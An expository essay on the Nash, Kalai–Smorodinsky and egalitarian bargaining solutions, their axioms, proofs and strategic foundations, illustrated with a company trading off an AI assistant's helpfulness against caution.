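# Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian bargaining solutions as rules for compromise between two objectives

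## Two conflicting objectives as two bargainers

Bargaining theory is the part of game theory that deals with agreements between two parties when many possible agreements would benefit both, but the parties prefer different ones. The modern theory goes back to Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), which treated wage talks between an employer and a union, trade between two states, and a monopolist facing a single buyer as one mathematical problem.

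The mathematics of bargaining between people also applies to conflicting objectives. An engineer may have two objectives for one system, an official may answer to two ministries, and a person may find two rival moral theories about equally convincing. If the two favor different options and neither outranks the other, one can treat them as two bargainers who must either agree on an option or fall back on a default. The three best-known rules for choosing the agreement are the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions.

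### An assistant with two scores

Suppose a company must choose a policy for how its AI assistant responds to requests that might be dangerous. It scores each policy on helpfulness, u1, and caution, u2. Answering every request scores (10, 0), and refusing every doubtful request scores (0, 5). The company can achieve any pair of nonnegative scores with u1 + 2·u2 ≤ 10. When u1 + 2·u2 = 10, each extra point of caution lowers helpfulness by two points.

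These figures are invented, but the conflict also occurs in practice. Developers often train assistants using a reward model, a second model that scores responses in place of a human judge. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compared reward models trained for helpfulness, for harmlessness and for both. The models trained for both did not consistently match, or even come close to, the single-objective ones. The two objectives do not always conflict, though. On several adversarial tests of helpfulness, the harmlessness model did better than the helpfulness model.

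*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) gives examples of how the trade-off affects the replies a user sees. Asked for a sexually explicit scene, a model with a weight of 0.8 on harmlessness refused flatly. With equal weights it still refused, but offered to write a romantic scene instead. On an innocent request for personal advice, both settings produced the same core advice to apologise, listen and take responsibility, and differed mainly in tone. A real trade-off is therefore probably steep in some places and nearly flat in others. The example here assumes a two-for-one exchange throughout to keep the arithmetic easy.

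### Utilities, lotteries and the feasible set

A utility is a number for how good one bargainer considers an option. Nash took his notion of utility from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, who tied it to gambles. In Nash's example, Mr Smith may get a Buick, a Cadillac, or a coin toss between the two, and his utility for the coin toss must be the average of his utilities for the two cars. Because of this condition, the numbers record how strongly he prefers one thing to another, not just the order in which he ranks them. The zero and the unit are still arbitrary. If u represents his preferences, so does a·u + b for any positive a, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit record the same temperatures. Likewise, a caution scale from 0 to 5 and one from 0 to 10 can express the same judgements.

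Lotteries also enlarge the set of options. The company could toss a coin for each request and apply the permissive policy on heads and the strict one on tails, for expected scores of (5, 2.5). Other odds give the other points on the straight line between (10, 0) and (0, 5). As Narahari (2012) explains in *The Two Person Bargaining Problem*, if the pairs x and y are both available, so is αx + (1−α)y, since the parties can plan to carry out x with probability α and y with probability 1−α. The feasible set contains every pair of utilities that some option or lottery would give the two bargainers. Lotteries make this set convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

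This step assumes that each bargainer values a lottery at its average. That assumption would fail if the company judged caution by the worst response the assistant might give. The coin toss would then be no more cautious than the permissive policy, and it would score (5, 0) instead of (5, 2.5). In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) face the same difficulty with moral theories that treat risk in a similar way, and say they do not know how to adapt the bargaining approach to them.

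Much of the feasible set can be ruled out because both bargainers could do better. The pair (4, 2), for instance, is worse on both scores than (5, 2.5), which is also feasible. The Pareto frontier consists of the feasible pairs from which neither bargainer can gain without the other losing. In the example it is the line u1 + 2·u2 = 10, and the bargainers disagree only about which point on it to choose.

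The last part of the problem is the disagreement point, d, which is the pair of utilities that results, or is assumed to result, if the bargainers reach no compromise. In the example, d is (0, 0). A bargainer's gain is its utility at the outcome minus its utility at d, so for now gains equal scores.

A bargaining "solution" is a rule that takes any feasible set and disagreement point and returns one feasible pair. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, distinguishes two readings of such a rule: a description of what negotiators will agree on, or a prescription of the kind an arbitrator might give. Nash leaned towards description. His solution is what each person should expect to get, given that both are highly rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's tastes, though he also speaks of "fair bargains". Only the prescriptive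 reading makes sense for the company, because there are no negotiators whose agreement could be predicted. We should therefore judge a rule by whether we can defend its choices.

All three rules depend only on the feasible set and d, so two problems that share both get the same answer, however different they are in substance. Kıbrıs notes that critics of the theory have objected to this. If two companies had the same feasible set and d, but a caution score of 5 stood for avoided rudeness in one and avoided poisonings in the other, the rules would still give the same pair of scores for both. Any difference that matters has to be built into the scores or d beforehand.

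### Why a weighted sum does not settle the matter

A simpler alternative to bargaining is to give each score a weight, add the weighted scores and take the option with the highest total. Equal weights look neutral. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025), which presents a method for training a language model on several objectives at once, starts with weights of one half each for helpfulness and harmlessness.

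In the example, equal weights select (10, 0), which gives everything to helpfulness. Its total is 10, against 7.5 for (5, 2.5) and 5 for (0, 5). If the company doubles the weight on caution, every point on the frontier has a total of exactly 10, so the rule no longer selects a single point. With any higher weight on caution, it selects (0, 5), which gives everything to caution. These abrupt changes are partly due to the straight frontier, since on a curved one a weighted sum can select a point in the middle.

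The dependence on units is more serious, because no change in the shape of the frontier removes it. Suppose the weights are equal again, but every caution score is doubled, so that the strict policy gets 10 instead of 5. The frontier now runs from (10, 0) to (0, 10), and every point on it has the same total. Equal weights clearly favoured helpfulness before and now produce a tie, although neither the policies nor anyone's opinion of how cautious they are has changed. "Equal weights" therefore has no definite meaning until someone says how much helpfulness a point of caution is worth. In *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, one model rates helpfulness and another rates harm (with its sign reversed), and it is hard to see why a point from one should be worth the same as a point from the other.

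Chen and Hooker (2020), in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model*, similarly object that when a formula combines total benefit with a measure of fairness, it is unclear in practice what a given weight means. Kıbrıs adds that the plain sum does not depend on the disagreement point. If d were (0, 1), the equally weighted sum would still be highest at (10, 0), where caution gets 0, less than its fallback of 1.

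Weighted sums are a problem when nobody has explained the weights. A company with good grounds for trading two points of helpfulness for one of caution could use those weights, and would only need some way to break the tie.

### The three rules and their answers

The Nash solution is the feasible outcome that maximises the product of the two gains:

(u1 − d1) × (u2 − d2)

On the frontier, u1 equals 10 − 2·u2, so the product is (10 − 2·u2) × u2, which peaks at u2 = 2.5 and gives the solution (5, 2.5). Chen and Hooker draw this as the largest rectangle with one corner at the disagreement point and the opposite corner in the feasible set. The rectangle has no area at either end of the frontier, so the rule avoids the extremes that the weighted sum jumps between.

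Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a different rule. Their solution is the frontier outcome at which both bargainers get the same fraction of their largest possible gain:

(u1 − d1) / (b1 − d1) = (u2 − d2) / (b2 − d2)

Here (b1, b2) is the ideal point, the best utility each bargainer could get without pushing the other below d. In the example it is (10, 5). Each bargainer can have half of its largest gain, so the solution is again (5, 2.5).

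The egalitarian solution, which comes from Kalai (1977), in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, is the best feasible outcome at which both gains are equal in size:

u1 − d1 = u2 − d2

With both scores equal to u, the frontier requires 3u = 10, so the answer is (3.33, 3.33).

The first two rules agree here because the frontier is a single straight line and d is at the corner of the triangle beneath it, but they can differ when the frontier is curved. Kıbrıs works through such a case, in which the European Union and a candidate country negotiate over a tariff. The Union's utility falls linearly as the tariff rises, while the candidate's utility is the square root of the tariff. The Nash solution gives the Union 0.67 and the candidate 0.58, while the other two rules give each of them 0.62.

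Doubling the caution scores shows another difference between the rules. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions still pick the same policy, because doubling all of one side's gains doesn't change which policy has the largest product of gains or what fraction of the possible gain each policy delivers. The egalitarian solution moves to the policy that scored (5, 2.5) on the old scale. Like the weighted sum, it depends on the units, and it makes sense only if utilities are comparable, meaning that a unit of gain for one bargainer can be meaningfully compared with a unit for the other. Kalai acknowledged this in the subtitle of his paper, "Interpersonal Utility Comparisons".

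### What is literal and what is metaphor

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes a bargaining problem as an optimisation problem with several objectives and a reference point, and the three solutions as ways of turning those objectives into a single quantity to optimise. In that sense, everything so far applies literally to the assistant, because the scores and the frontier exist and a computer could find any of the three solutions.

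The first part of the metaphor is the disagreement point, the outcome if the two bargainers fail to agree. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack consider swapping a book, a ball, a pen, a knife and other small goods, and each keeps what he owns if they can't agree. In the tariff case, failure means that the old tariff stays in force and the candidate stays out of the Union. Kıbrıs stresses that either side can bring about disagreement alone by saying no, whereas any other outcome needs the consent of both. Neither side therefore has to accept less than it could get by walking away, which is a large part of why the disagreement point matters.

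Helpfulness and caution do not actually negotiate, so there is no fact about what would happen if negotiations failed. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt take the same view of moral theories, calling the talk of bargaining "only metaphorical". For them, the task is to choose a disagreement point that makes the resulting advice satisfactory. Garrido-Merchán likewise treats the disagreement point as something the designer must specify, and observes that designers usually leave it implicit.

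So someone has to stipulate d, and the choice affects the outcome. Setting d at (0, 0) assumes that without a compromise the assistant would be both useless and reckless. But the company might just as naturally say that without a compromise it would not release the assistant at all. Helpfulness would then get 0, while caution would arguably get its full 5, since an assistant that nobody can use harms nobody. With d at (0, 5), the only feasible pair that leaves neither side below its fallback is (0, 5) itself, which is the best possible outcome for caution. Chen and Hooker warn that an unfair starting point can lead to an unfair outcome even when the bargaining is perfectly rational. When the bargainers are people, one can at least reply that the starting point is real, but this defence is not available when they are two scores.

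Bargaining solutions replace one number that the company must justify, the weight, with two, the coordinates of d. The coordinates can be easier to justify, because a disagreement point can correspond to a state of affairs, such as "no release" or "keep last year's model", which people can describe and argue about without first agreeing on what a point of caution is worth. Once they have settled on that state of affairs, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions pick the same policy whatever units the two scores use.

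## The case for the Nash solution: maximise the product of gains

Many rules give the same result whatever units the two scores use, so this property alone does not justify multiplying gains. Nash wrote down conditions that a rule should meet and proved that only maximising the product of gains meets them all. His supporters have since added two arguments, one about percentage gains and one about what rational negotiators would agree on.

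### Four axioms

Economists call such conditions axioms. Nash's four are:

1. Pareto optimality: the rule always picks a point on the Pareto frontier.
2. Symmetry: if the feasible set and d stay the same when the two bargainers swap places, both get the same utility.
3. Scale invariance: changing the zero or unit of one bargainer's utility leaves the chosen option unchanged.
4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some options drop out, but d and the chosen option remain, the rule still chooses that option.

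Pareto optimality is easy to defend, because no company would knowingly choose a policy that is worse on both scores than another available policy. For Nash, symmetry "expresses equality of bargaining skill". The company has two scores rather than two bargainers, so here symmetry means that only the feasible set and d may favour one score over the other. Nash did not list scale invariance separately because he had already defined utilities as having no fixed unit.

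Independence is the least obvious of the four, and Nash gave an argument for it. If two rational people would choose a certain bargain from a large set, they should also be willing to agree in advance to ignore some of the bargains they would not have chosen. They would then have a smaller set and no reason to change their minds. Kıbrıs prefers the name "contraction independence", because economists dispute whether the lost options are irrelevant. Kalai and Smorodinsky built their rule on the view that those options are relevant.

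The assistant example doesn't need the independence axiom. Scale invariance lets us double the caution scores, which makes the feasible set symmetric. Symmetry and Pareto optimality then require (5, 5), which is (5, 2.5) on the original scale. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also satisfies these three axioms, so it must give the same answer. Independence matters when the frontier is curved or lopsided.

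### Why only the product satisfies them

In any feasible set S that contains some point better than d for both bargainers, exactly one point x has the largest product of gains. If two different points tied for the largest product, the point halfway between them would also be feasible, and its product would be larger. The proof shows in four steps that a rule satisfying the axioms must choose x.

1. Subtract d from every pair of utilities, then divide each bargainer's utilities by its gain at x. Now d is (0, 0) and x is (1, 1). This divides every product of gains by the same number, so (1, 1) still has the largest product, and no point of S has a product above 1. By scale invariance, a rule that picks (1, 1) in the new units picks x in the old ones.

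2. Every point of S now satisfies u1 + u2 ≤ 2. Suppose some point y had a larger sum, say (2, 0.5). Because S is convex, it would contain the whole line from (1, 1) to y. A tenth of the way along is (1.1, 0.95), with a product of 1.045, which is impossible. In general, a fraction ε of the way along, the product is 1 + ε(y1 + y2 − 2) + ε²(y1 − 1)(y2 − 1). When ε is small enough, the last term is too small to cancel the middle one, and the product exceeds 1.

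3. Consider the larger triangle T with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). It is symmetric, so the rule must choose a point with u1 = u2. Pareto optimality leaves only (1, 1).

4. S is what remains of T after some options drop out, and (1, 1) is still there. By independence, the rule chooses (1, 1) from S as well, which is x in the original units.

Nash drew a square instead of a triangle, and Kıbrıs extends the triangle downwards, so that the larger set also covers any feasible points worse than d. The argument is otherwise the same.

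The product rule satisfies the axioms. An outcome cannot have the largest product if one side could do better without making the other worse off. Swapping the bargainers leaves every product unchanged, changing a unit multiplies every product by the same number, and removing options cannot raise the product of any option that remains.

The argument depends most on its last step, where we infer the rule's choice from the real set S from what it would choose if the set were T, which includes unavailable options. Anyone who thinks those extra options could properly affect the choice can accept the first three steps and reject the conclusion.

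### Percentages instead of points

The second step of the proof also gives a more practical description of the rule. In the rescaled units both gains are 1 at the Nash point, so moving to (1.1, 0.85) would raise one gain by 10 per cent and lower the other by 15 per cent. Since no feasible pair adds up to more than 2, no available move from the Nash point raises one side's gain by a larger percentage than it lowers the other's. From any other outcome at which both sides gain something, moving to the Nash point gives one side a percentage increase larger than any percentage decrease for the other. Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, use calculus to derive the same condition, that at the solution a small change raises one utility and lowers the other at the same proportional rate.

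In the assistant example, moving from (6, 2) to (5, 2.5) reduces the helpfulness gain by 17 per cent and raises the caution gain by 25 per cent, so it is an improvement under the rule. Moving from (4, 3) to (3, 3.5) reduces the helpfulness gain by 25 per cent and raises the caution gain by only 17 per cent, so it is not. Because percentages have no unit, nobody has to decide how many points of helpfulness a point of caution is worth.

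The second step also implies that each side gets at least half of its largest possible gain. If no pair adds up to more than 2, and neither side falls below 0, then neither can get more than 2, which is twice what it gets at the Nash point. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the same guarantee, but under the egalitarian solution a side can get less than half. In the example, helpfulness gets a third of its largest possible gain.

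However, scale invariance can also ignore real changes in the stakes. In *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, Volij and Winter (2002) imagine two people dividing 50 poker chips, each worth one cent to its owner. Each chip then becomes worth two cents to the second player. If both players value money in proportion to its amount, this only doubles the second player's utilities, so scale invariance requires the same division of chips. But the stakes have changed here, not just the scale used to measure utility. Volij and Winter think one could defend the result, but they point out that the usual reason for the axiom doesn't cover it.

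The company could face the same problem. Suppose the assistant moves to a setting where every refusal prevents twice as much harm, so the caution scores double. The Nash solution keeps the same policy. Many people would want a stricter one, and to get it they would have to change d or give caution more weight.

### What two negotiators would agree on

Nash's axioms describe the result of a negotiation but not its course. Economists have tried to model the course with games that have definite rules, working out what two self-interested players would do. In Rubinstein's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982), two players take turns proposing how to split a pie. The other player accepts the proposal or refuses it and continues the bargaining.

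Something has to make refusal costly, or the players could go on forever. In one version, each refusal carries a small probability p that the talks collapse and both sides get d. Suppose one negotiator represents helpfulness and another represents caution, and neither believes a threat that the other would have no reason to carry out. Each then offers the other just enough to make waiting pointless. If u is the agreement when the helpfulness negotiator goes first, and v the agreement when the caution negotiator does, then with d at (0, 0):

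v1 = (1 − p) × u1 and u2 = (1 − p) × v2

With p at 0.1, u is (5.26, 2.37) and v is (4.74, 2.63), so going first helps a little. With p at 0.01, they are (5.03, 2.49) and (4.97, 2.51). The two equations imply that u1 × u2 = v1 × v2, so the two agreements always have the same product of gains. As p shrinks, both approach the point where the product is largest, from opposite sides. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, showed that the outcome approaches the Nash solution whether the pressure to agree comes from the risk of breakdown or from impatience.

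The underlying idea doesn't require a timetable of offers. Suppose the two negotiators are about to settle on (5, 2.5), and the helpfulness negotiator demands (6, 2) instead. The helpfulness negotiator does better to insist on 6 than to take 5 as long as the chance of breakdown is below one in six. But the caution negotiator would rather insist on 2.5 than accept 2 as long as that chance is below one in five. So the caution negotiator can stand firm at every level of risk that the helpfulness negotiator would accept. Only at the Nash point can each side answer every demand in this way. Rubinstein, Thomson and Safra (1992), in *On the Interpretation of the Nash Bargaining Solution and Its Extension*, argue for defining the solution in everyday language, partly because this makes the connection with strategic models easier to see.

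Other games also lead to the Nash solution. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, describe one that Nash proposed in 1953, in which both players simultaneously name the utility they want. If the demands are compatible, both get what they asked for, and otherwise both get d. Any efficient split can be an equilibrium of this game, since neither player gains by asking for more or less. Nash then made the players slightly unsure which pairs of demands are feasible. Asking for more now raises the risk of getting only d, and as the uncertainty vanishes, the demands converge on the pair with the largest product of gains. Kıbrıs reports a game by van Damme (1986) in which the players propose bargaining rules instead of outcomes, and the set of available outcomes shrinks when the two rules pick different outcomes. For a large class of rules, the only equilibrium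 is for both players to propose the Nash solution.

But these results depend on the bargaining procedure. Rubinstein found that the first player gets the whole pie if each round of delay costs each player a fixed sum and the first player's sum is smaller. If two equally patient players must divide a dollar into whole cents, any division can be an equilibrium when they are patient enough. Moulin (1984) gives a game that leads to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution instead. It begins with an auction for the right to propose first, and Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein doubt that this counts as bargaining in the ordinary sense.

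They also say that their theory has only "peripheral relevance" to what a just agreement is, or how a reasonable arbiter would settle a dispute. This is a serious limitation for the company, which needs a prescription. When applied to two scores, the strategic argument shows only what equally placed representatives would agree to, and the company must still decide whether to adopt that agreement. *Fair Bargains* addresses the arbiter's question with a principle that combines Pareto optimality with indifference to who gets what. That principle requires some comparison of utilities between people, which Nash's axioms avoid.

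### Unequal weights

The company may believe that helpfulness matters more than caution, or the reverse. The asymmetric Nash solution allows for this by giving each gain an exponent. With weight p on the first bargainer, where p now stands for a weight and not a risk, it maximises

(u1 − d1)^p × (u2 − d2)^(1−p)

Kıbrıs notes that the rules of this form are exactly those that satisfy all of Nash's axioms except symmetry. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum without moving the maximum, so the same rule maximises

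p × log(u1 − d1) + (1 − p) × log(u2 − d2)

The Nash solution maximises a weighted sum of the logarithms of gains, rather than of raw utilities. Doubling all the caution scores adds the same constant to every option's total, so the ranking doesn't change. The logarithm also falls without limit as a gain approaches zero, so a bargainer with any weight gets something.

In the assistant example, the Nash solution with weight p on helpfulness is (10p, 5(1 − p)), so each side gets a fraction of its largest possible gain equal to its weight. A weight of 0.8 on helpfulness gives (8, 1), whereas maximising a weighted sum with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would give (10, 0). A lottery that maximised helpfulness alone with probability p, and caution alone otherwise, would produce the same expected scores as the Nash solution. On a curved frontier, the Nash solution can do better than that lottery for both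 sides, and it never does worse for either.

In negotiations between people, the exponents stand for bargaining power, and the alternating-offers game gives one explanation of where that power comes from. When impatience drives the players to agree, each exponent is inversely proportional to that player's discount rate, the rate at which a delayed payoff loses value. If both value the pie in proportion to their share, a player who discounts twice as fast as the other gets a third of it. Two scores have no discount rates, so somebody has to choose p by judging how important each objective is. The company then has to justify a weight again, although this one keeps its meaning when someone changes the units.

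### Diminishing returns and aversion to risk

The tariff negotiation from Kıbrıs, in which the Nash solution differed from the other two rules, has the same mathematics as the following budget problem. Suppose a company divides a budget of 1 between two objectives. The first receives a share x and has utility u1 = x. The second receives the rest and has utility u2 = √(1 − x), so each extra bit of money helps it less than the last. Without an agreement, neither gets anything.

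The Nash solution maximises x√(1 − x). Squaring this doesn't move the maximum, so we can maximise x²(1 − x) instead. Its slope is 2x − 3x², which is zero at x = 2/3. Each side's largest possible gain is 1, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions both require x = √(1 − x), which gives x ≈ 0.618. The second objective receives 33 per cent of the money under the Nash solution and 38 per cent under the other two.

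The difference arises because the Nash solution depends on percentage changes in utility. From an even split, moving a hundredth of the budget to the first objective raises its utility by 2 per cent, from 0.50 to 0.51, and lowers the other's by about 1 per cent, from 0.707 to 0.700. Such transfers increase the product of the utilities until the two percentages match, which happens when the first objective has two-thirds of the budget. Rausser and Simon describe this in terms of elasticity, the percentage by which a bargainer's utility rises when its share rises by one per cent. Here the elasticities are 1 for the first objective and 1/2 for the second, and the money divides in the same ratio, two to one.

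For a person, the same curve would express an attitude to risk. Someone with the second utility function would be equally happy with a quarter of the budget for certain and an even chance of getting all of it. Such a person has a lot to fear from a breakdown, and an opponent who knows this can hold out for more. Kıbrıs reports that Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler (1981) proved more generally that, under both the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, a bargainer does better when its opponent becomes more averse to risk. In this example, the effect is larger under the Nash solution.

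The Nash solution gives people a reason to understate their aversion to risk. Kıbrıs cites a result by Crawford and Varian (1979) that each side does best by claiming the least risk-averse preferences it can, whatever the other side claims. When they are dividing a single good, both sides therefore claim to be risk-neutral and get equal shares.

The effect may not make sense even for people. Volij and Winter point out that when two risk-averse people divide a dollar, the Nash solution gives them fixed shares with no gamble involved, yet those shares depend on their attitudes to risk. Nash's model includes no probability that the talks fail, which might otherwise explain this. Volij and Winter attribute it to the standard theory of utility, which uses one curve for both the value of extra money and the dislike of risk. Using a theory by Yaari that separates the two, they find that if both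 people are risk-averse, making one of them more so doesn't change the division.

The effect can also disappear or reverse within the standard theory. Rausser and Simon show that a bargainer can be more averse than another to nearly every risk and still get a better deal, provided the exceptions are risks of breakdown or something almost as bad. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, consider agreements that are gambles and could leave someone worse off than disagreement. A more risk-averse player then needs better terms to accept. Osborne studies a strategic model in which each side waits for the other to give in, and finds that a bargainer can do worse when its opponent becomes more risk-averse.

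A person who gets less because they are timid may have a fair complaint, but an objective's utility curve only records how quickly extra resources stop helping. Suppose the second objective's utility were (1 − x)^0.1, which rises steeply at first and then flattens. The Nash solution would give it 9 per cent of the budget, which would achieve 79 per cent of its largest possible utility. If most of the benefit of safety testing comes from the first few tests, it seems reasonable to spend most of the remaining money elsewhere.

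That defence works only if the curve is real, and a score's curve may be an accident of how someone built the score. Suppose the company replaces each caution score in the assistant example with its square root. The policies keep the same order on caution, but the Nash solution moves from the policy at (5, 2.5) on the old scale to the one at (6.67, 1.67). Cutting caution's weight from a half to a third would have the same effect. Scale invariance doesn't prevent this, because it covers only changes of zero and unit, not changes in the shape of the scale.

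Kıbrıs reports a proof by Shapley (1969) that, for two bargainers with a continuous range of options, any rule that uses only the order in which each side ranks the options either lets one side dictate or always chooses disagreement. INET's *Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake* observes that two people who both simply want more cake have identical rankings, so such a rule could treat them differently only because of what happens if they fail to agree. Rankings are therefore not enough, and the company has to settle the shape of the caution scale some other way, for instance by asking whether it would be indifferent between a certain score of 2.5 and an even chance of 0 or 5.

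## The case for the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution: equal fractions of the possible gain

Anyone who rejects Nash's independence axiom needs something to replace it, because many rules satisfy his other three axioms of Pareto optimality, symmetry and scale invariance. Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced independence with the condition that, roughly, a bargainer should not lose when its own possibilities improve. They proved that, for two bargainers, only one rule satisfies this condition and the other three axioms.

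### The line from disagreement to the ideal point

On a graph, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the point where the straight line from d to the ideal point leaves the feasible set. In the assistant example, the line runs from (0, 0) towards (10, 5) and leaves the feasible set at (5, 2.5). The ideal point is not feasible because no policy maximizes both helpfulness and caution. At every point on the line, both scores have risen by the same fraction of their possible gain, so the last feasible point gives the highest fraction that both can have.

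This fraction has a meaning that doesn't depend on units. Because utilities represent preferences over gambles, a bargainer values half of its largest possible gain as much as a gamble with equal chances of its best outcome and disagreement. At the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, both bargainers would need the same chance of their best outcome before they preferred a gamble between that outcome and disagreement to the agreement.

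Howard Raiffa had proposed the rule in 1953. *An Impossibility Result Concerning n-Person Bargaining Games* (Roth, 1979) explains that Raiffa was thinking of an impartial arbiter, and that the ideal point reflects the players' "potential aspirations". Luce and Raiffa's book *Games and Decisions* (1957) also discussed levels of aspiration. Someone who could have hoped for a great deal may see an offer differently from someone who could never have hoped for much more, even if neither would have got what they hoped for. The name "Raiffa solution" is ambiguous because *Axiomatic Characterizations of the Raiffa and the Kalai-Smorodinsky Solutions* uses it for a separate rule that Raiffa proposed in 1951.

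### Monotonicity and the proof

Kalai and Smorodinsky's condition is now usually called individual monotonicity. It requires that if new options appear while d and the best that bargainer 1 could get stay the same, bargainer 2 must not end up with less than before. The same holds with the bargainers swapped.

Kalai and Smorodinsky proved that, for two bargainers, only their rule satisfies Pareto optimality, symmetry, scale invariance and individual monotonicity. Kıbrıs gives a short proof, which assumes that bargainers can throw utility away down to the level of d. For example, if (1, 0.4) is feasible and d is (0, 0), then (1, 0) is feasible too.

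1. As in Nash's proof, scale invariance lets us change the units, here so that d is (0, 0) and the ideal point is (1, 1). The line between them is now the diagonal, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is some point (k, k).

2. Let T be the set with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (k, k) and (0, 1). It is symmetric, so a rule that satisfies symmetry and Pareto optimality must choose (k, k) from it.

3. The real feasible set S contains all of T and has the same ideal point. Going from T to S therefore adds options without changing either bargainer's best case. By individual monotonicity, neither bargainer can get less than k from S.

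4. No point of S gives one bargainer more than k and the other at least k. Suppose S did contain such a point, say (k, k + 0.1). A lottery that usually gave this outcome, but occasionally gave bargainer 1 its best outcome, would put both bargainers above k. The diagonal would then have continued past (k, k) before leaving S, which contradicts step 1. So the rule must choose (k, k).

Nash's proof goes from a larger set, which includes options the bargainers don't have, to the real one. In this proof, T lies inside S, so the argument never relies on what the bargainers would have chosen if they had such options. An objection to Nash's last step on that ground doesn't apply here.

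The rule satisfies the condition. If new options appear and bargainer 1's best case stays the same, the line to the ideal point can only become steeper, in favour of bargainer 2. If bargainer 2 got less than before, bargainer 1 would also get less. Both would then be worse off than at the old solution, which is still available, so the new solution would violate Pareto optimality.

Step 3 uses only an expansion that leaves both coordinates of the ideal point unchanged. Roth points out that a weaker axiom, restricted monotonicity, is therefore enough. It requires that neither bargainer lose when the feasible set grows and the ideal point doesn't move. *A characterization of the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution by disagreement point monotonicity* derives the rule without either axiom, by combining a restricted form of independence with the requirement that a bargainer get more when its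 own disagreement utility rises.

### An improvement that costs caution

The Nash solution violates even restricted monotonicity, as Kalai and Smorodinsky showed with a numerical example. To apply their example to the assistant, we measure both scores from 0 to 1 and put d at (0, 0). At first, the feasible set has corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.75, 0.75). Then the company gets better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones, and the corners become (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0.7).

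At every level of helpfulness, the company can now get at least as much caution as before. The highest possible caution score rises from 0.75 to 0.775 when helpfulness is 0.75, and from 0 to 0.7 when helpfulness is 1. Yet the Nash solution moves from (0.75, 0.75) to (1, 0.7), so the assistant becomes less cautious. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution starts at the same point and moves to about (0.77, 0.77), so both scores rise.

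Kalai and Smorodinsky thought that bargainer 2 has good reason to demand more in the new situation than in the old one. The argument is natural when the bargainers are people. If two departments share a system and one finds an improvement that would leave it worse off, it has a reason not to report it. When the bargainers are scores, the team responsible for caution could still withhold a better detector, and under the Nash solution it might be right to expect that the detector would lower its score.

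A supporter of the Nash solution can answer that (1, 0.7) is a good bargain. Moving there from (0.77, 0.77) raises helpfulness by 30 per cent and lowers caution by 9 per cent. Bargainer 1 can also make the argument that Kalai and Smorodinsky made for bargainer 2, because with caution at 0.7, the highest possible helpfulness score has risen from about 0.77 to 1. Many people who looked only at the new set of policies would probably prefer full helpfulness with slightly less caution.

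The example therefore counts most strongly against the Nash solution when the company has made a promise about change over time, such as that better technology will never make the assistant less cautious. Even then, the company could keep its promise by setting a minimum caution score. *The Bargaining Problem Revisited* (1982) argues that letting bargainers have a minimum utility point is more reasonable than adopting the monotonicity axiom. Similarly, the company could require a caution score of at least 0.75 and maximise the product of gains subject to that. The result would be about (0.83, 0.75), which is more helpful than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and no less cautious than the old policy.

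### When an objective's best case shrinks

The assistant example, with its original scores, counts against the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Suppose the company can no longer use any policy that scores above 2.5 on caution. The Nash solution stays at (5, 2.5), as independence requires. But the ideal point falls from (10, 5) to (10, 2.5), which flattens the line towards it. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution therefore moves to (6.67, 1.67), where the line now meets the frontier and each score is two-thirds of the way to its largest possible gain. The caution score falls by a third, although the policy at (5, 2.5) is still available.

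Which response is better depends partly on why the best case shrank. Suppose a regulator has forbidden the strictest policies because they turn away too many people with legitimate questions. The Nash solution then seems to give the better answer. A caution score of 2.5 still prevents as much harm as before, and the company wasn't going to use the forbidden policies anyway. It would be odd to tell users that the assistant had become more permissive because the strictest policies were banned.

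The case looks different if the two bargainers are principals, such as two ministries that share the system. At (5, 2.5), the ministry responsible for caution now gets the most it could get, while the other gets half of its maximum. The second ministry could fairly ask why it should make all the concessions. Its complaint depends on what each side could have had, which we must ignore under the independence axiom once the relevant options have gone.

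The philosopher David Gauthier built a theory of morality on this idea. He defined a party's relative concession as what it gives up from its best case, divided by the difference between its best case and disagreement. At (5, 2.5) under the cap, the relative concession is one half for helpfulness and zero for caution. Gauthier's principle of minimax relative concession selects the outcome that minimizes the largest relative concession. For two bargainers this is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which in this example gives each a relative concession of one third. Chen and Hooker suggest that one might also defend the rule as the result of repeated bargaining in which each player tries to limit its own relative concession.

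Whether negotiators would settle on the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution seems to depend on how freely they can revise their claims. In *Revising Claims and Resisting Ultimatums in Bargaining Problems*, Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn (2004) study a game in which two players start by making claims. Each accepts a compromise only if they can't gain by pursuing their own claim in an ultimatum, and the player who offers less resistance to the other's claim may propose the compromise. If the players can't revise their claims, they make compatible ones and reach the Nash solution. If they can revise them without limit, both claim the maximum and reach the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. So a bargainer's best case matters most when they can make an extravagant opening claim without penalty.

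The argument from aspirations is weaker for objectives than for people, because objectives have no claims or hopes. It becomes somewhat stronger when an objective represents people who would notice how much each side had conceded.

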